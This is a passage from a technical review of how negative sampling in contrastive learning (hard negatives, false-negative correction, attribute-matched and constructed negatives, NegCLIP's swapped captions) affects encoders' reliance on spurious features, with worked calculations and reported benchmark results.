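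The pictures of arrows on coloured backgrounds show why. With ordinary negatives, an encoder that output only the hue had a spread part of 0.82, the lowest possible value at a temperature of 0.5. If all the negatives for a red picture are also red, the hue encoder gives them all the same output as the anchor, and its spread part rises to 2, the same as a collapsed encoder's. An encoder that outputs the arrow's direction still scores 0.82, because the red pictures contain arrows in every direction.

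To reach the minimum, the outputs must cover the circle evenly within each hue. Their distribution is then the same for red pictures as for blue ones, which is the definition of suppression. (The appendix prints the spread part of the loss with a minus sign, under which the proof would fail, but this is evidently a slip.)

The proposition guarantees that the shared feature disappears, but not that the encoder learns the feature a user wants. Suppose the encoder outputs the sum of the arrow's angle and the hue's angle. Within each hue, the outputs cover the circle evenly, so the loss is at its minimum. But the outputs also have the same distribution for every arrow direction, so nobody could recover the direction from them either. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an encoder, but the proposition doesn't rule it out.

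Hard negatives approximate the condition in the proposition. If an encoder distinguishes images by their background, its hard negatives are those that share the anchor's background, and focusing strongly on them makes the background useless for telling images apart. Unlike the negatives in the proposition, though, hard negatives stop sharing the anchor's background as soon as the encoder stops relying on it. Only negatives matched to the anchor on a named attribute would keep that attribute useless throughout training.

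### Correcting for false negatives

The closest negatives are also the most likely to belong to the anchor's class. The sampler handles this with a correction from *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (Chuang, Robinson and colleagues, 2020). "Debiased" here refers to sampling bias, the presence of false negatives among randomly drawn ones. An encoder debiased in this sense may still rely entirely on the background.

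To see what false negatives cost, Chuang and colleagues trained one encoder on CIFAR-10 with negatives drawn at random and another with negatives that labels had confirmed as belonging to other classes. The second was more accurate. Their correction tries to close the gap without labels. Suppose a share π of all examples belongs to the anchor's class. An average over all examples is then a mixture of an average over that class, with weight π, and an average over the rest. Subtracting the first part leaves an estimate for the rest:

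$$g = \frac{1}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s_i^-/\tau} \;-\; \pi\, e^{s^+/\tau}\right)$$

The first average is over the N negatives in the batch. The second should be over other members of the anchor's class, but the program can't identify them, so it uses the positive instead. N times g then replaces the sum over negatives in InfoNCE. A lower limit keeps g from becoming negative.

In the first worked example, the negatives' terms averaged 2.27 and the positive's term was 4.95. With ten equally common classes, π is 0.1, and g is (2.27 − 0.50)/0.9, or about 1.97. The corrected sum is 3.94 instead of 4.54, and the loss falls from 0.65 to 0.59.

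The correction raised SimCLR's accuracy by 4.26 points on STL10. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it raised another contrastive method's accuracy from 73.58% to 74.6%. The smaller gain makes sense, because with 100 classes only about one negative in a hundred is false.

One weakness of the correction is that π depends on the task. It is about 0.5 for telling cows from camels, but much smaller for telling breeds of cattle apart. *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) points out another weakness, which is that the method uses the same constant for every example although some classes are more common than others.

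The positive also makes the anchor's class look closer to the anchor than it is, because two views of one cow resemble each other more than two different cows do. With π at 0.5, the subtraction in the example gives 2.27 − 2.48, which is below zero. The lower limit replaces this result, so the negatives have no effect on the update.

*I-Con* (2025) argues that because the correction changes the denominator, the fraction in the loss is no longer a probability, which makes the method hard to extend to clustering or to training with labels. It proposes leaving the fraction unchanged and making the target less certain instead, so that training no longer treats the positive as the only possible right answer.

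The correction's most important limitation for spurious features is that it subtracts one amount from the total without identifying which negatives are false. Unless g reaches its lower limit, the relative push on each negative doesn't change, so another cow on grass still receives as large a share of the push as before.

### How hard is too hard?

Robinson, Chuang and colleagues tested hardness and the correction on STL10, separately and together. SimCLR's accuracy was 80.15% with neither, about 84% with either one alone, and 87.44% with both. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy rose from 53.4% with SimCLR to 53.7% with the correction and 57.0% with both. The benefit on CIFAR-10 was slight and disappeared as the number of negatives grew, though it was still 0.4 points in a separate test with MoCo and 65,536 negatives. On graphs, the method matched or beat the baseline on all eight data sets. Results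 on sentences were mixed.

As β increased and the negatives became harder, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 67.73% at β = 0 to 69.61% at 0.5, then fell to 67.68% at 2 and 65.54% at 6. To find out why, the researchers used labels to draw each positive from the anchor's whole class, but still drew the negatives without labels. Accuracy then rose with β until it levelled off. They conclude that a large β does harm because the correction only partly removes the effect of false negatives when the positives are just copies of the anchor.

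Starting with hard negatives and reducing β in steps made the choice of initial β less critical. Increasing β in steps worked about as well. These results don't suggest that hardness matters most early in training, when an encoder might first learn a shortcut, but the experiment measured only average accuracy on ordinary data.

### Hard negatives in biased data

The cow and camel example had one negative of each kind, but biased data contain very few conflicting examples. Suppose 95% of the animals follow the association, as in the earlier test set, and a cow on grass has 1,000 negatives. The encoder still represents mainly the background, and gives other cows on grass a similarity of 0.9 to this one. The table shows each group's share of the weight, with β at 5 on the plain cosine scale as before. The last column shows the shares after using labels to remove the other cows from the negatives.

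| Negatives | Number | Similarity | Equal weights | Hard weights | Hard weights, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 0.9 | 47.5% | 95.6% | none |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0.8 | 2.5% | 3.1% | 74.2% |
| Cows on a beach | 25 | 0.3 | 2.5% | 0.3% | none |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 0.0 | 47.5% | 1.1% | 25.8% |

Without labels, the sampler barely increases the weight on camels on grass, the negatives that would train the encoder to represent the animal. Almost all the weight goes to other cows on grass. These share the ground and the species with the anchor, so pushing them away favours details that distinguish one cow from another. The exact similarities matter little, because cows on grass outnumber camels on grass by 19 to 1 and would get most of the weight even if the encoder couldn't distinguish the two animals.

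Class labels change this. Within the 500 camels, weighting by hardness raises the share of the weight on camels on grass from 5% to 74%. Hardness can therefore be used to pick out conflicting examples, but in strongly biased data this requires class labels.

In *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) first exclude every negative with the anchor's label, then weight the rest by similarity to the anchor. Their method was clearly more accurate in downstream classification than supervised contrastive learning without hardness weighting.

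Jiang and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited negatives, the hard-sampling loss with labels is never higher than the one without labels, so reducing the loss without labels lowers an upper bound on the loss with labels. The proof assumes that, for every anchor, hard negatives from its own class are on average closer to it than hard negatives from other classes. They consider this reasonable for a good encoder.

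The assumption can fail when the encoder relies on the background. In the same data and with the same kind of encoder, if the anchor is a cow on a beach, most other cows are on grass and have a similarity of 0.3 to the anchor, while most camels are on sand and have a similarity of 0.8. At a temperature of 0.5, the average term in the loss is about 4.0 for hard negatives from the anchor's class and 4.9 for those from the other class. The assumption fails here for the conflicting examples, which matter most to a user worried about spurious features.

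The sampler's theory also depends heavily on labels. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues prove that, as β and the number of negatives grow without limit, the best encoder gives all members of a class the same output and puts the classes as far apart as possible. Such an encoder would ignore the background. But the theorem assumes that positives come from the anchor's whole class, so a cow on grass can be paired with a cow on a beach, and that there are no false negatives. When positives are augmented copies of the same image, both views of a cow usually show the same ground, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the encoder to ignore it.

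### Using a biased encoder to find hard negatives

In *Difficulty-based Sampling for Debiased Contrastive Representation Learning*, Jang and Wang argue that negatives which break a spurious association tend to be hard negatives, lying close to the anchor. If most birds in the data appear against the sky, for example, a bird on water is hard to distinguish from an anchor that shows a frog on water. To find such negatives without labels, they train a second, deliberately biased encoder.

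The biased encoder minimises the squared distance to the positive minus the squared distance to the negative. The further away a negative already is, the more strongly this loss pushes it, so easy negatives dominate training and the encoder neglects the hard ones. The main encoder then compares its own distance to each negative, D, with the biased encoder's distance, D_b, after rescaling both within the batch. It multiplies the negative's term in the contrastive loss by

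$$w = 1 + \frac{D}{D + D_b}$$

The weight approaches 2 when the biased encoder places a negative much closer to the anchor than the main encoder does, and 1 in the opposite case. Suppose the anchor is a cow on grass. A camel on grass at a distance of 0.1 in the biased encoder and 0.5 in the main one gets a weight of 1 + 0.5/0.6, or 1.83. A cow on a beach, at distances of 0.9 and 0.2, gets 1.18. This improves on plain similarity because the cow on the beach, a false negative, counts for less even when the main encoder places it close to the anchor.

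Another cow on grass, at a distance of 0.1 in both encoders, gets a weight of 1.5. The method therefore correctly ranks the camel on grass above it, but no weight can be more than twice another, and cows on grass are 19 times as common as camels on grass in the biased data. Jang and Wang also use the correction for false negatives, which has the limits described above. They report higher accuracy and less bias than related methods on images and tabular data.

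Their account treats "hard" and "bias-conflicting" as the same thing. But whether a negative is hard depends on the anchor, and whether it conflicts with the association does not, so the two match only for some anchors. For the rare cow on a beach, the hardest negatives from the other class are camels on sand, which follow the association.

### Testing the worst group

Few studies seem to have directly tested how hard-negative samplers affect worst-group accuracy. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues measured average accuracy and training speed. Their sampler matched SimCLR's 400-epoch accuracy after 60 epochs on STL10 and 125 on CIFAR-100. These gains are useful, but they don't show whether the encoder relies less on spurious features.

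Later work on hard negatives often has other aims. *Unsupervised Training of Vision Transformers with Synthetic Negatives* (2025), for example, tries to learn more discriminative features in general. It generates artificial negatives from the hardest real ones in MoCo's queue, and varies how hard they are and how many it adds.

*BindCLIP* (2026), a method for finding drug candidates by matching small molecules to protein pockets, explicitly addresses shortcuts. It adds negatives that closely resemble the molecule known to fit, so that crude cues no longer separate the right molecule from the wrong ones. Because these added molecules serve as negatives for every pocket, training can push them into one remote region of the embedding space, where they are easy to recognise as negatives. To prevent this, an extra loss term keeps each one near the molecule it resembles.

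The closest thing to a direct test uses class labels. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) uses a contrastive loss to search a trained network for a smaller subnetwork that depends less on spurious features. It compares several choices of positives and negatives by average and worst-group accuracy. One option takes negatives from the anchor's cluster but a different class, much like hard negatives chosen with labels. How well this works depends on how pure the clusters are. The paper also argues that ordinary supervised contrastive learning, which chooses examples by class alone, may strengthen a spurious association by pulling examples that already share it closer together.

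*Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) also aims to reduce worst-group error, using class labels but no labels for the spurious attribute. *SpurCon* (2026), a method for medical images, infers the spurious attribute from a few examples that experts chose. Because all three methods use class labels, their results can't show how harder negatives affect an encoder trained without class labels.

A cleaner test would be to pretrain the same encoder on corrupted CIFAR-10 several times, changing only β, and then train a group-balanced probe on each resulting encoder. The Trifeature results suggest that a larger β would help if the noise is the easier feature. The calculation for biased data suggests that the benefit would shrink as the share of aligned images rose from 95% to 99.5%, because more of the hardest negatives would share both the noise and the object with the anchor.

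## Can negatives be matched to remove a known spurious feature?

Hard negatives change with the encoder, so they can weaken the core feature. A developer who already knows that the background is the problem can instead choose negatives by background label, so that every negative for a cow on grass also shows grass. Matching negatives on an attribute in this way reduces the information the encoder captures about that attribute. But a spurious attribute is correlated with the class, so matching can also reduce the information the encoder captures about the class.

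### One attribute value at a time

In a collection of faces, both views of a photograph show a person of the same gender, while about half the negatives show someone of the other gender. An encoder can therefore rule out half the negatives by gender alone. Ma, Tsai and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Contrastive Learning for Improving Fairness in Self-Supervised Learning*, remove this incentive by changing how the program fills a batch. It first picks a value of the attribute, such as "female", and then draws only photographs with that value. The next batch may contain only men. The loss is still InfoNCE, but for an anchor with attribute value z, the sum covers only negatives that share it:

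$$L_z = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_{i:\, z_i = z} e^{s_i^-/\tau}}$$

Ma and colleagues call this conditional contrastive learning. They prove that training with it raises a lower bound on the conditional mutual information between the two views, which is the information the views share beyond the attribute. This explains why training doesn't reward the encoder for learning gender, but not why the encoder would drop gender, because an encoder that stored gender alongside everything else would have the same conditional mutual information.

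The penalty comes from the fixed length of the output vectors. Suppose an encoder spends a quarter of the squared length on gender. In a batch of women, every negative then has a similarity of about 0.25 to the anchor instead of 0. With 1,000 negatives, a temperature of 0.5 and identical positives, the loss rises from 4.9 to 5.4. The encoder can lower the loss again by using that part of its output for something that differs between women. This agrees with the proposition in the previous section that a feature shared by all the negatives disappears at the lowest loss.

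### Tests on gender, race and age

Ma and colleagues first tested whether ordinary contrastive learning treats groups less equally than supervised learning does. They trained two ResNet-18 networks, one contrastively and one with labels. The two reached almost the same accuracy (80.1% and 80.4%), but the contrastive network had a much larger equalised-odds gap between groups (0.541 compared with 0.186).

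When a classifier predicts who has a high income, its equalised-odds gap is the difference between men and women in the share of high earners it finds, plus the difference in the share of low earners it wrongly flags. A gap of zero means the error rates are the same for men and women, but worst-group accuracy can still be poor because both groups' error rates may be high.

They then compared SimCLR with and without matching on five sets of personal records and two collections of faces. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, on six of their nine tasks.

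| Task | Matched attribute | Accuracy, SimCLR | Accuracy, matched | Gap, SimCLR | Gap, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | Gender | 83.1 | 85.4 | 0.410 | 0.070 |
| Crime level (Crime) | Race | 82.1 | 82.6 | 0.530 | 0.224 |
| Credit approval (German) | Age | 72.5 | 74.3 | 0.382 | 0.128 |
| Attractive (CelebA) | Gender | 81.7 | 82.1 | 0.212 | 0.101 |
| Wavy hair (CelebA) | Gender | 67.7 | 67.7 | 0.355 | 0.189 |
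| Smiling (CelebA) | Gender | 89.3 | 89.7 | 0.142 | 0.060 |

The gap fell on all nine tasks, while accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +2.3 points. A rise in accuracy is a little surprising when an encoder loses information, but competition between features may explain it, because an encoder that no longer uses capacity for gender has more for other features. The results have no margins of error, so some of the smaller gains may be noise.

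Matching did not remove gender completely. On the attractiveness task, the classifier's positive rates for men and women still differed by 20 percentage points, down from 28. This may be because the representation before the projection head still encodes gender.

### Attributes with few exact matches

Filling a batch with examples that share one attribute value works for gender. It is harder for age, because a collection may contain very few 80-year-olds, and harder still for a continuous attribute such as the exact shade of a background. Matching on several attributes at once is also harder. In one collection of 11,788 bird photographs labeled with 312 yes-or-no attributes, each combination that occurs has on average 1.001 photographs, so almost no photograph has an exact match.

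The method in Tsai, Li and colleagues (2022), *Conditional Contrastive Learning with Kernel*, keeps the whole batch and weights each example by how similar its attribute is to the anchor's. For an anchor i in a batch of b examples, the loss is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ii}/\tau} + (b-1)\sum_{j=1}^{b} w_{ij}\, e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}, \qquad W = (K + \lambda I)^{-1} K$$

Here s_ii is the anchor's similarity to its own positive, and s_ij is the anchor's similarity to a view of example j. K is a table of similarities between the attribute values in the batch, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that the user sets.

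In a batch of three digits on red, orange and blue backgrounds, suppose red and orange have a similarity of 0.8, and blue has a similarity of 0 to both. With λ at 1 and the red digit as the anchor, the orange digit has a weight of 0.24. The blue digit, which the encoder could have ruled out by colour, has a weight of 0 and no longer affects the loss.

The sum also includes the anchor's own positive, which gets a weight of 0.40, so the choice of λ matters. If λ is 0.01, the positive's weight rises to 0.97 and the orange digit's weight falls to 0.02. The loss then compares the positive almost entirely with itself, so the encoder learns very little.

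Tsai and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 handwritten digits, each on a background of random colour. One probe identified the digit and another predicted the colour. A larger colour-prediction error means the encoder holds less information about colour. As a simpler alternative, they grouped the colours into ten clusters and drew all negatives from the anchor's cluster.

Nielsen and Nguyen (2024), in *An Attention-Based Framework for Fair Contrastive Learning*, later ran two variants on the same data. They object that a fixed similarity measure builds in an assumption about which examples cause bias, so their method learns the examples' weights during training. Their sparse variant also discards examples whose colour is very different from the anchor's.

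| Negatives | Digit accuracy (%) | Colour prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.1 | 48.8 |
| From the same colour cluster | 85.9 | 64.9 |
| Weighted by a fixed similarity | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| Learned weights | 85.7 | 68.4 |
| Learned weights, distant colours discarded | 86.4 | 74.0 |

All four kinds of matching removed some colour information without reducing digit accuracy. The differences in accuracy are about as large as the margins of error, and the fixed weights did no better than ten clusters, which are much simpler. With more clusters, the encoder generally lost more colour information, but digit accuracy fell. The results don't include the error for an encoder with no colour information, so it is unclear how much colour information remained.

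Learned weights may favour easy negatives, because training adjusts them to lower the loss and favouring easy negatives is the easiest way to do that. If the encoder still represents colour, the easy negatives are those with a different colour from the anchor's. Nielsen and Nguyen guard against one shortcut of this kind by leaving out a further set of adjustable weights that could have brought the loss to zero. The colour errors suggest that their program did not simply choose easy negatives, but the larger error in the sparse variant, which cannot use the most distant colours, is consistent with some tendency to favour them.

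The framework by Tsai and colleagues also gives a hard-negative method if the "attribute" is the encoder's own output for the anchor. This method raised accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet from 77.8% to 81.2%. Tsai and colleagues also chose positives with similar attributes, which teaches the encoder those attributes, whereas choosing negatives with similar attributes can remove them. With matched positives, accuracy at classifying 200 bird species rose from 14.1% to 29.9%.

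### When the class goes with the attribute

The colours in the digit experiment were random, so the encoder could discard them without losing information about the digits, but a spurious attribute predicts the class. Nielsen and Nguyen tested such a case on CelebA, where the task was to predict whether someone had labelled a face "attractive". They matched negatives jointly on age and gender, which are both strongly correlated with that label. Ordinary SimCLR reached 77.7% accuracy with an equalised-odds gap of 39.6 points. Fixed weights reduced the gap to between 20.8 and 22.4 points, but accuracy also fell, to between 69.9% and 71.1%. Learned weights gave 73.7% accuracy and a gap of 23.5 points, while the sparse variant gave 70.4% and 18.7 points.

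Some loss of this kind is unavoidable if matching works perfectly. Suppose 95% of cows stand on grass and 95% of camels on sand. An output that identified every animal would also predict the ground 95% of the time, so an output with no information about the ground can't identify every animal. The proposition about shared features avoids this conflict by assuming that the features are independent. A user worried about spurious features would be content with an encoder that reveals no more about the ground than the animal does, but matching on the ground alone pushes it to reveal nothing about the ground at all.

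Matching also changes how much learning the animal lowers the loss. Suppose an anchor has 1,000 negatives and the temperature is 0.5. Suppose also that an encoder using only one feature gives a similarity of 1 to examples that share that feature with the anchor and 0 to the others. Ordinary negatives differ from the anchor in species half the time and in ground half the time, so learning either feature lowers the loss by 0.57, from an initial 6.91.

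With matched negatives, learning the ground doesn't lower the loss, as intended. But 950 of the 1,000 negatives for a cow on grass are other cows on grass, so knowing the species rules out only the 50 camels. Averaged over cows and camels, learning the species lowers the loss by only 0.13. The species is now more useful than the ground, but less useful than details that tell one cow from another.

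This may explain why accuracy falls much more in some studies than in others. Ma and colleagues also predicted attractiveness on CelebA but matched only on gender, and accuracy did not fall. Their encoder kept a good deal of information about gender, as the remaining 20-point difference shows, so it avoided the full loss of accuracy. The studies also trained their networks differently, and their accuracies are not directly comparable.

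### Labels, and information that a later task needs

Matching requires the attribute's value for every pretraining example, and large collections rarely have these labels. A group-balanced probe needs them only for the much smaller set that trains the final classifier. Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of possible combinations, so Ma and colleagues suggest compressing long lists of attributes before matching on them.

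The fixed weights add computing time, because inverting the table of similarities takes time proportional to the cube of the batch size. Tsai and colleagues consider this negligible next to the time needed to train the network. Nielsen and Nguyen reduce it to time proportional to the square of the batch size, and to less than that in the sparse variant.

A more serious drawback is that matching removes the attribute for every later task, whereas a balanced probe leaves it in the encoder. Ma and colleagues give the example of a medical diagnosis model, which may need information about a patient's gender.

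Negatives can sometimes be matched on an attribute without labels. A speech recording usually has one speaker, so drawing all negatives from the anchor's recording matches them on voice, microphone and room. If the task is to identify which stretch of speech followed a given one, an encoder can easily reject candidates from other speakers by voice, but candidates from the same speaker differ mainly in what is said. Training with same-recording negatives should therefore make the encoder better for transcription and worse for speaker identification.

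The same reasoning applies to heart and brain signals, where each recording comes from one patient. Drawing negatives from the same patient removes the reward for recognising individuals, which would help an encoder that has to work on new people. It also removes the reward for encoding anything else that stays constant throughout the recording. An irregular heartbeat that comes and goes would still distinguish one segment from another, but a chronic disease would not, so the encoder might discard signs of the disease along with the patient's identity.

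### Negatives made from the anchor

A program can also make a matched negative from the anchor, without labels. *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics* (Ge, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) does this to make encoders rely less on texture and local detail and more on shape. For each image, it adds a negative that keeps the texture but destroys the shape. An encoder that relies on fur will give a dog and its scrambled copy similar representations. To separate them, the encoder has to use something the copy lacks.

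They made the negatives in two ways:

- For texture negatives, they cut one patch from the centre of the image and one from a random place, usually 96 × 96 pixels each. A texture-synthesis program then grew a new image of 224 × 224 pixels by repeatedly copying pixels whose surroundings matched. Each image had one texture negative, which stayed the same throughout training.
- For patch negatives, they cut many square patches from random places in the image and tiled them to fill a new one. The patches measured between 16 and 72 pixels across, with a new size and new positions each time. A size of 56, for example, gives 16 patches. This takes almost no time, so the program can make the negatives during training.

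The extra negative enters InfoNCE as one more term in the denominator, alongside the ordinary negatives:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + e^{\alpha s^{\mathrm{ns}}/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s_i^-/\tau}}$$

Here s^ns is the anchor's similarity to its scrambled copy, and α sets how strongly the loss penalises that similarity. The scrambled copies were hard negatives from the start. In an encoder trained with ordinary MoCo, their average similarity to the anchor was about 0.30 for patch negatives and 0.35 for texture negatives, compared with almost 0 for ordinary negatives.

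The loss has only one extra term beside thousands of ordinary negatives, but α magnifies it. At a temperature of 0.2 and α = 1, training pushes away a patch negative with similarity 0.3 about 4.5 times as strongly as an ordinary negative with similarity 0. The ratio rises to 40 at α = 2 and 270 at α = 3.

Ge and colleagues trained encoders on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and tested linear probes on ordinary photographs and on four kinds of altered or unusual images. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

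| Training | Ordinary | Corrupted | Sketches | Stylised | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 77.88 | 43.08 | 28.24 | 16.20 | 32.92 |
| With texture negatives, α = 2 | 77.76 | 43.58 | 29.11 | 16.59 | 33.36 |
| With patch negatives, α = 2 | 79.35 | 45.13 | 31.76 | 17.37 | 34.78 |
| With patch negatives, α = 3 | 75.58 | 44.45 | 34.03 | 18.60 | 36.89 |

With α at 2, patch negatives improved every result. With α at 3, they raised accuracy on sketches to 5.8 points above MoCo's but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs to 2.3 points below MoCo's. Texture negatives helped less, probably because each image had only one, made from just two patches.

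In a single run on the full ImageNet dataset, the gains were much smaller, at 0.3 points on ordinary photographs and 1.1 on sketches. In the same comparison, a method that creates hard negatives by mixing the hardest existing ones did worse than plain MoCo on sketches (16.3% compared with 17.5%) and renditions (25.7% compared with 27.8%). This limited evidence suggests that what a negative shares with the anchor matters more than how hard it is.

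Patch negatives also work against the colour shortcut, since a scrambled copy has nearly the same colours as the original. When Ge and colleagues removed colour distortion from MoCo's augmentations, accuracy fell to 70.44%. Adding patch negatives raised it to 76.42%, close to the 77.88% with colour distortion. A suitable positive would have to lose every unwanted local feature while keeping the object recognisable. Ge and colleagues point out that it is much easier to destroy the object and use the result as a negative.

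Losing texture hurts tasks that need it. With α at 3, the encoder still recognised dogs 97.7% of the time, almost the same as before, but its accuracy at telling breeds apart fell from 72.9% to 67.6%.

These tests measure average accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images, so they don't show how the method affects the worst group under a spurious association. In principle it could help with the cow in the meadow. Shuffled patches of the photograph still show plenty of grass, so an encoder that relied on grass would represent the copy as too similar to the anchor. But the patches also show the cow's coat, so the method would discourage reliance on both the grass and the coat. It would do nothing about a spurious feature that has its own shape, such as a fence that appears behind most of the cows.

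### Matching with the help of class labels

Matching on an attribute alone fills the batch with false negatives when the attribute goes with the class. *Correct-N-Contrast* avoids this by using class labels, and guesses the spurious attribute from the mistakes of an ordinary classifier. With cows and camels, the method would work like this:

1. Train a classifier on the class labels in the usual way, with strong regularisation or an early stop so that it doesn't memorise individual images. On biased data it will rely largely on the ground, and will call most animals on grass "cow".
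2. Record its guess for every training image. The guess now serves as a label for the ground.
3. For each anchor, draw positives that have the same class but a different guess, and negatives that have a different class but the same guess. A cow on grass gets cows on sand as positives and camels on grass as negatives.
4. Train a new network on a weighted sum of the contrastive loss and an ordinary classification loss.

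The guesses are fairly good substitutes for the attribute, matching the true background 94.7% of the time on Waterbirds and the person's gender 84.0% of the time on CelebA.

A theorem in the paper supports pulling together examples of one class from different groups. If the encoder gives similar outputs for cows on grass and cows on sand, a linear classifier must treat them similarly, so the loss on the worse of the two groups can't be far above the average for cows. The bound also contains a term for sampling error, which is large for small groups. With two groups per class and 95% confidence, a group of 50 examples adds 0.77 times the largest possible loss. The theorem therefore guarantees very little for the rare groups that matter most, and support for the method has to come from its experimental results.

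The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. JTT ("Just Train Twice") is an earlier method that also starts by training one classifier, but then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

| Data set | Ordinary training | JTT | Correct-N-Contrast | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 0.0 | 74.5 | 77.4 | 78.5 |
| Waterbirds | 62.6 | 83.8 | 88.5 | 89.9 |
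| CelebA | 47.7 | 81.5 | 88.8 | 88.9 |
| CivilComments | 58.6 | 69.3 | 68.9 | 69.8 |

On average, Correct-N-Contrast beat JTT by 3.6 points and came within a point of group DRO, which needs group labels. It was slightly behind JTT on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments where the task is to detect toxic comments and the spurious attribute is a mention of a demographic group. Its average accuracy there was 81.7%, compared with 91.1% for JTT.

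The researchers then changed how they chose the pairs. These results, again worst-group accuracy in per cent, show how much the guided choice contributes.

| Positives | Negatives | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | Different class | 62.3 | 61.5 |
| Same class, different guess | Different class | 82.2 | 79.2 |
| Same class, different guess | Same guess, any class | 86.1 | 75.0 |
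| Same class, different guess | Different class, same guess | 88.5 | 88.8 |

When the program chose pairs by class alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.3%, no better than ordinary training. Using the guesses to choose only the positives raised it by 20 points, and matching the negatives as well added another 6. On CelebA, the gains were 18 and 10 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from positives that differ from the anchor in the spurious attribute, but the paper doesn't test matched negatives without guided positives, so the split could be different if the negatives were matched first.

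Using negatives that share the guess but can belong to any class comes closest to conditional contrastive learning. This scores 2 points lower than the full method on Waterbirds and 14 points lower on CelebA. The CelebA result has a margin of 5.9 points, but it fits the earlier calculation about false negatives.

The method also depends on the quality of the guesses. On coloured MNIST, worst-group accuracy was 80.6% when the true attribute was used instead of the guesses. It fell to 61.3% when each label had a 10% chance of being randomly replaced, and to 53.2% when the chance was 25%. JTT fell further, to 43.6%.

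Every step of Correct-N-Contrast relies on class labels, so its results show what well-matched pairs can do with supervision, which self-supervised learning lacks. A developer who knows the spurious attribute can still choose negatives that share it with the anchor, but many will be false negatives, meaning images of the anchor's own class. Without labels, the program also has no way to identify a cow on sand as a suitable positive for a cow on grass, so it would have to create one, for instance by giving the cow a new background.

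## Can chosen negatives create new shortcuts?

Patch negatives have straight seams where the tiles meet, so an encoder could tell them from real photographs by the seams alone. Any negative that a program constructs carries this risk. If it differs from real examples in some incidental way, the encoder can lower its loss by detecting that difference, without learning the one the developer intended.

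A constructed negative is never a positive, so any sign of its construction also identifies it as a wrong answer. Negatives drawn from the data don't have this weakness. In SimCLR, for example, every photograph that serves as a negative is also used as an anchor with its own positive, so no feature marks out the negatives as a group. Most of the evidence on constructed negatives comes from encoders for images and captions, such as CLIP, because swapping two words in a caption is an easy way to make a hard negative.

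### Rejecting a caption without the image

CLIP's ordinary negatives are the captions of other images. These rarely contain the same words as the right caption, so the encoder can usually find the right one from its words and ignore their order. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested this on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of the images, and still did so for 34.1% when the researchers shuffled all the words in every caption. They call such losses marginal, although this one is about a third, but the words alone clearly carry most of the information that CLIP uses. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes the problem to the comparison between images and captions, rather than to either one alone.

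Negatives made by swapping words in a caption are meant to make word order matter. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph captioned "Man swinging tennis racket while group of people watches". A program that swaps two nouns can turn this into "Group swinging tennis racket while man of people watches".

An encoder that ignores word order gives both captions the same similarity to the photograph. Even if it rules out every other caption, it can give the right one a probability of at most 50%, which is a loss of 0.69. It can bring this loss close to zero by learning to represent who is swinging the racket and comparing that with the image, as the developer intends. But it can also do so by giving a low similarity to any caption that contains a phrase like "man of people", whatever the image shows.

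The caption encoder can reach the second solution by itself. Its output vectors have a fixed length, so it can lower a caption's similarity to every image by putting part of that length into a direction that no image uses. The usual way of adding such negatives does not prevent this. In the loss that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used, the model has to match each image to its caption from among all the true and swapped captions in the batch. It also has to match each true caption to its image, but it does not do this for swapped captions because they have no matching image.

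### Training on swapped captions

Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with these negatives and called the result NegCLIP. Their program swapped nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or longer noun phrases. It also added real photographs that closely resembled those in the batch, with their captions. As a control, they fine-tuned CLIP on COCO without the added negatives.

They tested the encoders on their own benchmark, ARO. In the relation and attribute tests, the encoder chooses between a true caption and one with two elements swapped, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". In the word-order tests, it chooses between a true caption and four scrambled versions. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

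| Test | Guessing | CLIP | Control | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50 | 59 | 63 | 81 |
| Attributes | 50 | 62 | 65 | 71 |
| Word order, COCO | 20 | 46 | 36 | 86 |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 20 | 59 | 50 | 91 |

These are large gains, and the control shows that ordinary fine-tuning did not produce them. Ordinary fine-tuning even made CLIP worse at word order, which fits the idea that training with ordinary negatives doesn't reward attention to it. NegCLIP lost little accuracy on ImageNet, scoring 72%, compared with 75% for CLIP and 74% for the control.

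The results for individual relations are less encouraging. NegCLIP improved from 47% to 99% on "wearing", where the swapped caption has a shirt wearing a man. On "to the left of" and "to the right of", where both orders usually make sense, it stayed at 50%. These two relations make up nearly two thirds of the test cases but hardly affect the 81%, because that figure weights all relations equally. Other models also struggle with left and right, so the failure alone is not evidence of a shortcut.

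NegCLIP also got 75% on "in front of" but only 29% on "behind", and 86% on "on" but 43% on "under". An encoder would get scores like these if it didn't represent the relation at all and rated captions higher when they named the more prominent object first. The control shows the same pattern for "in front of" and "behind", so some of this bias probably comes from COCO's captions rather than the swapped negatives.

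### Solving the tests without images

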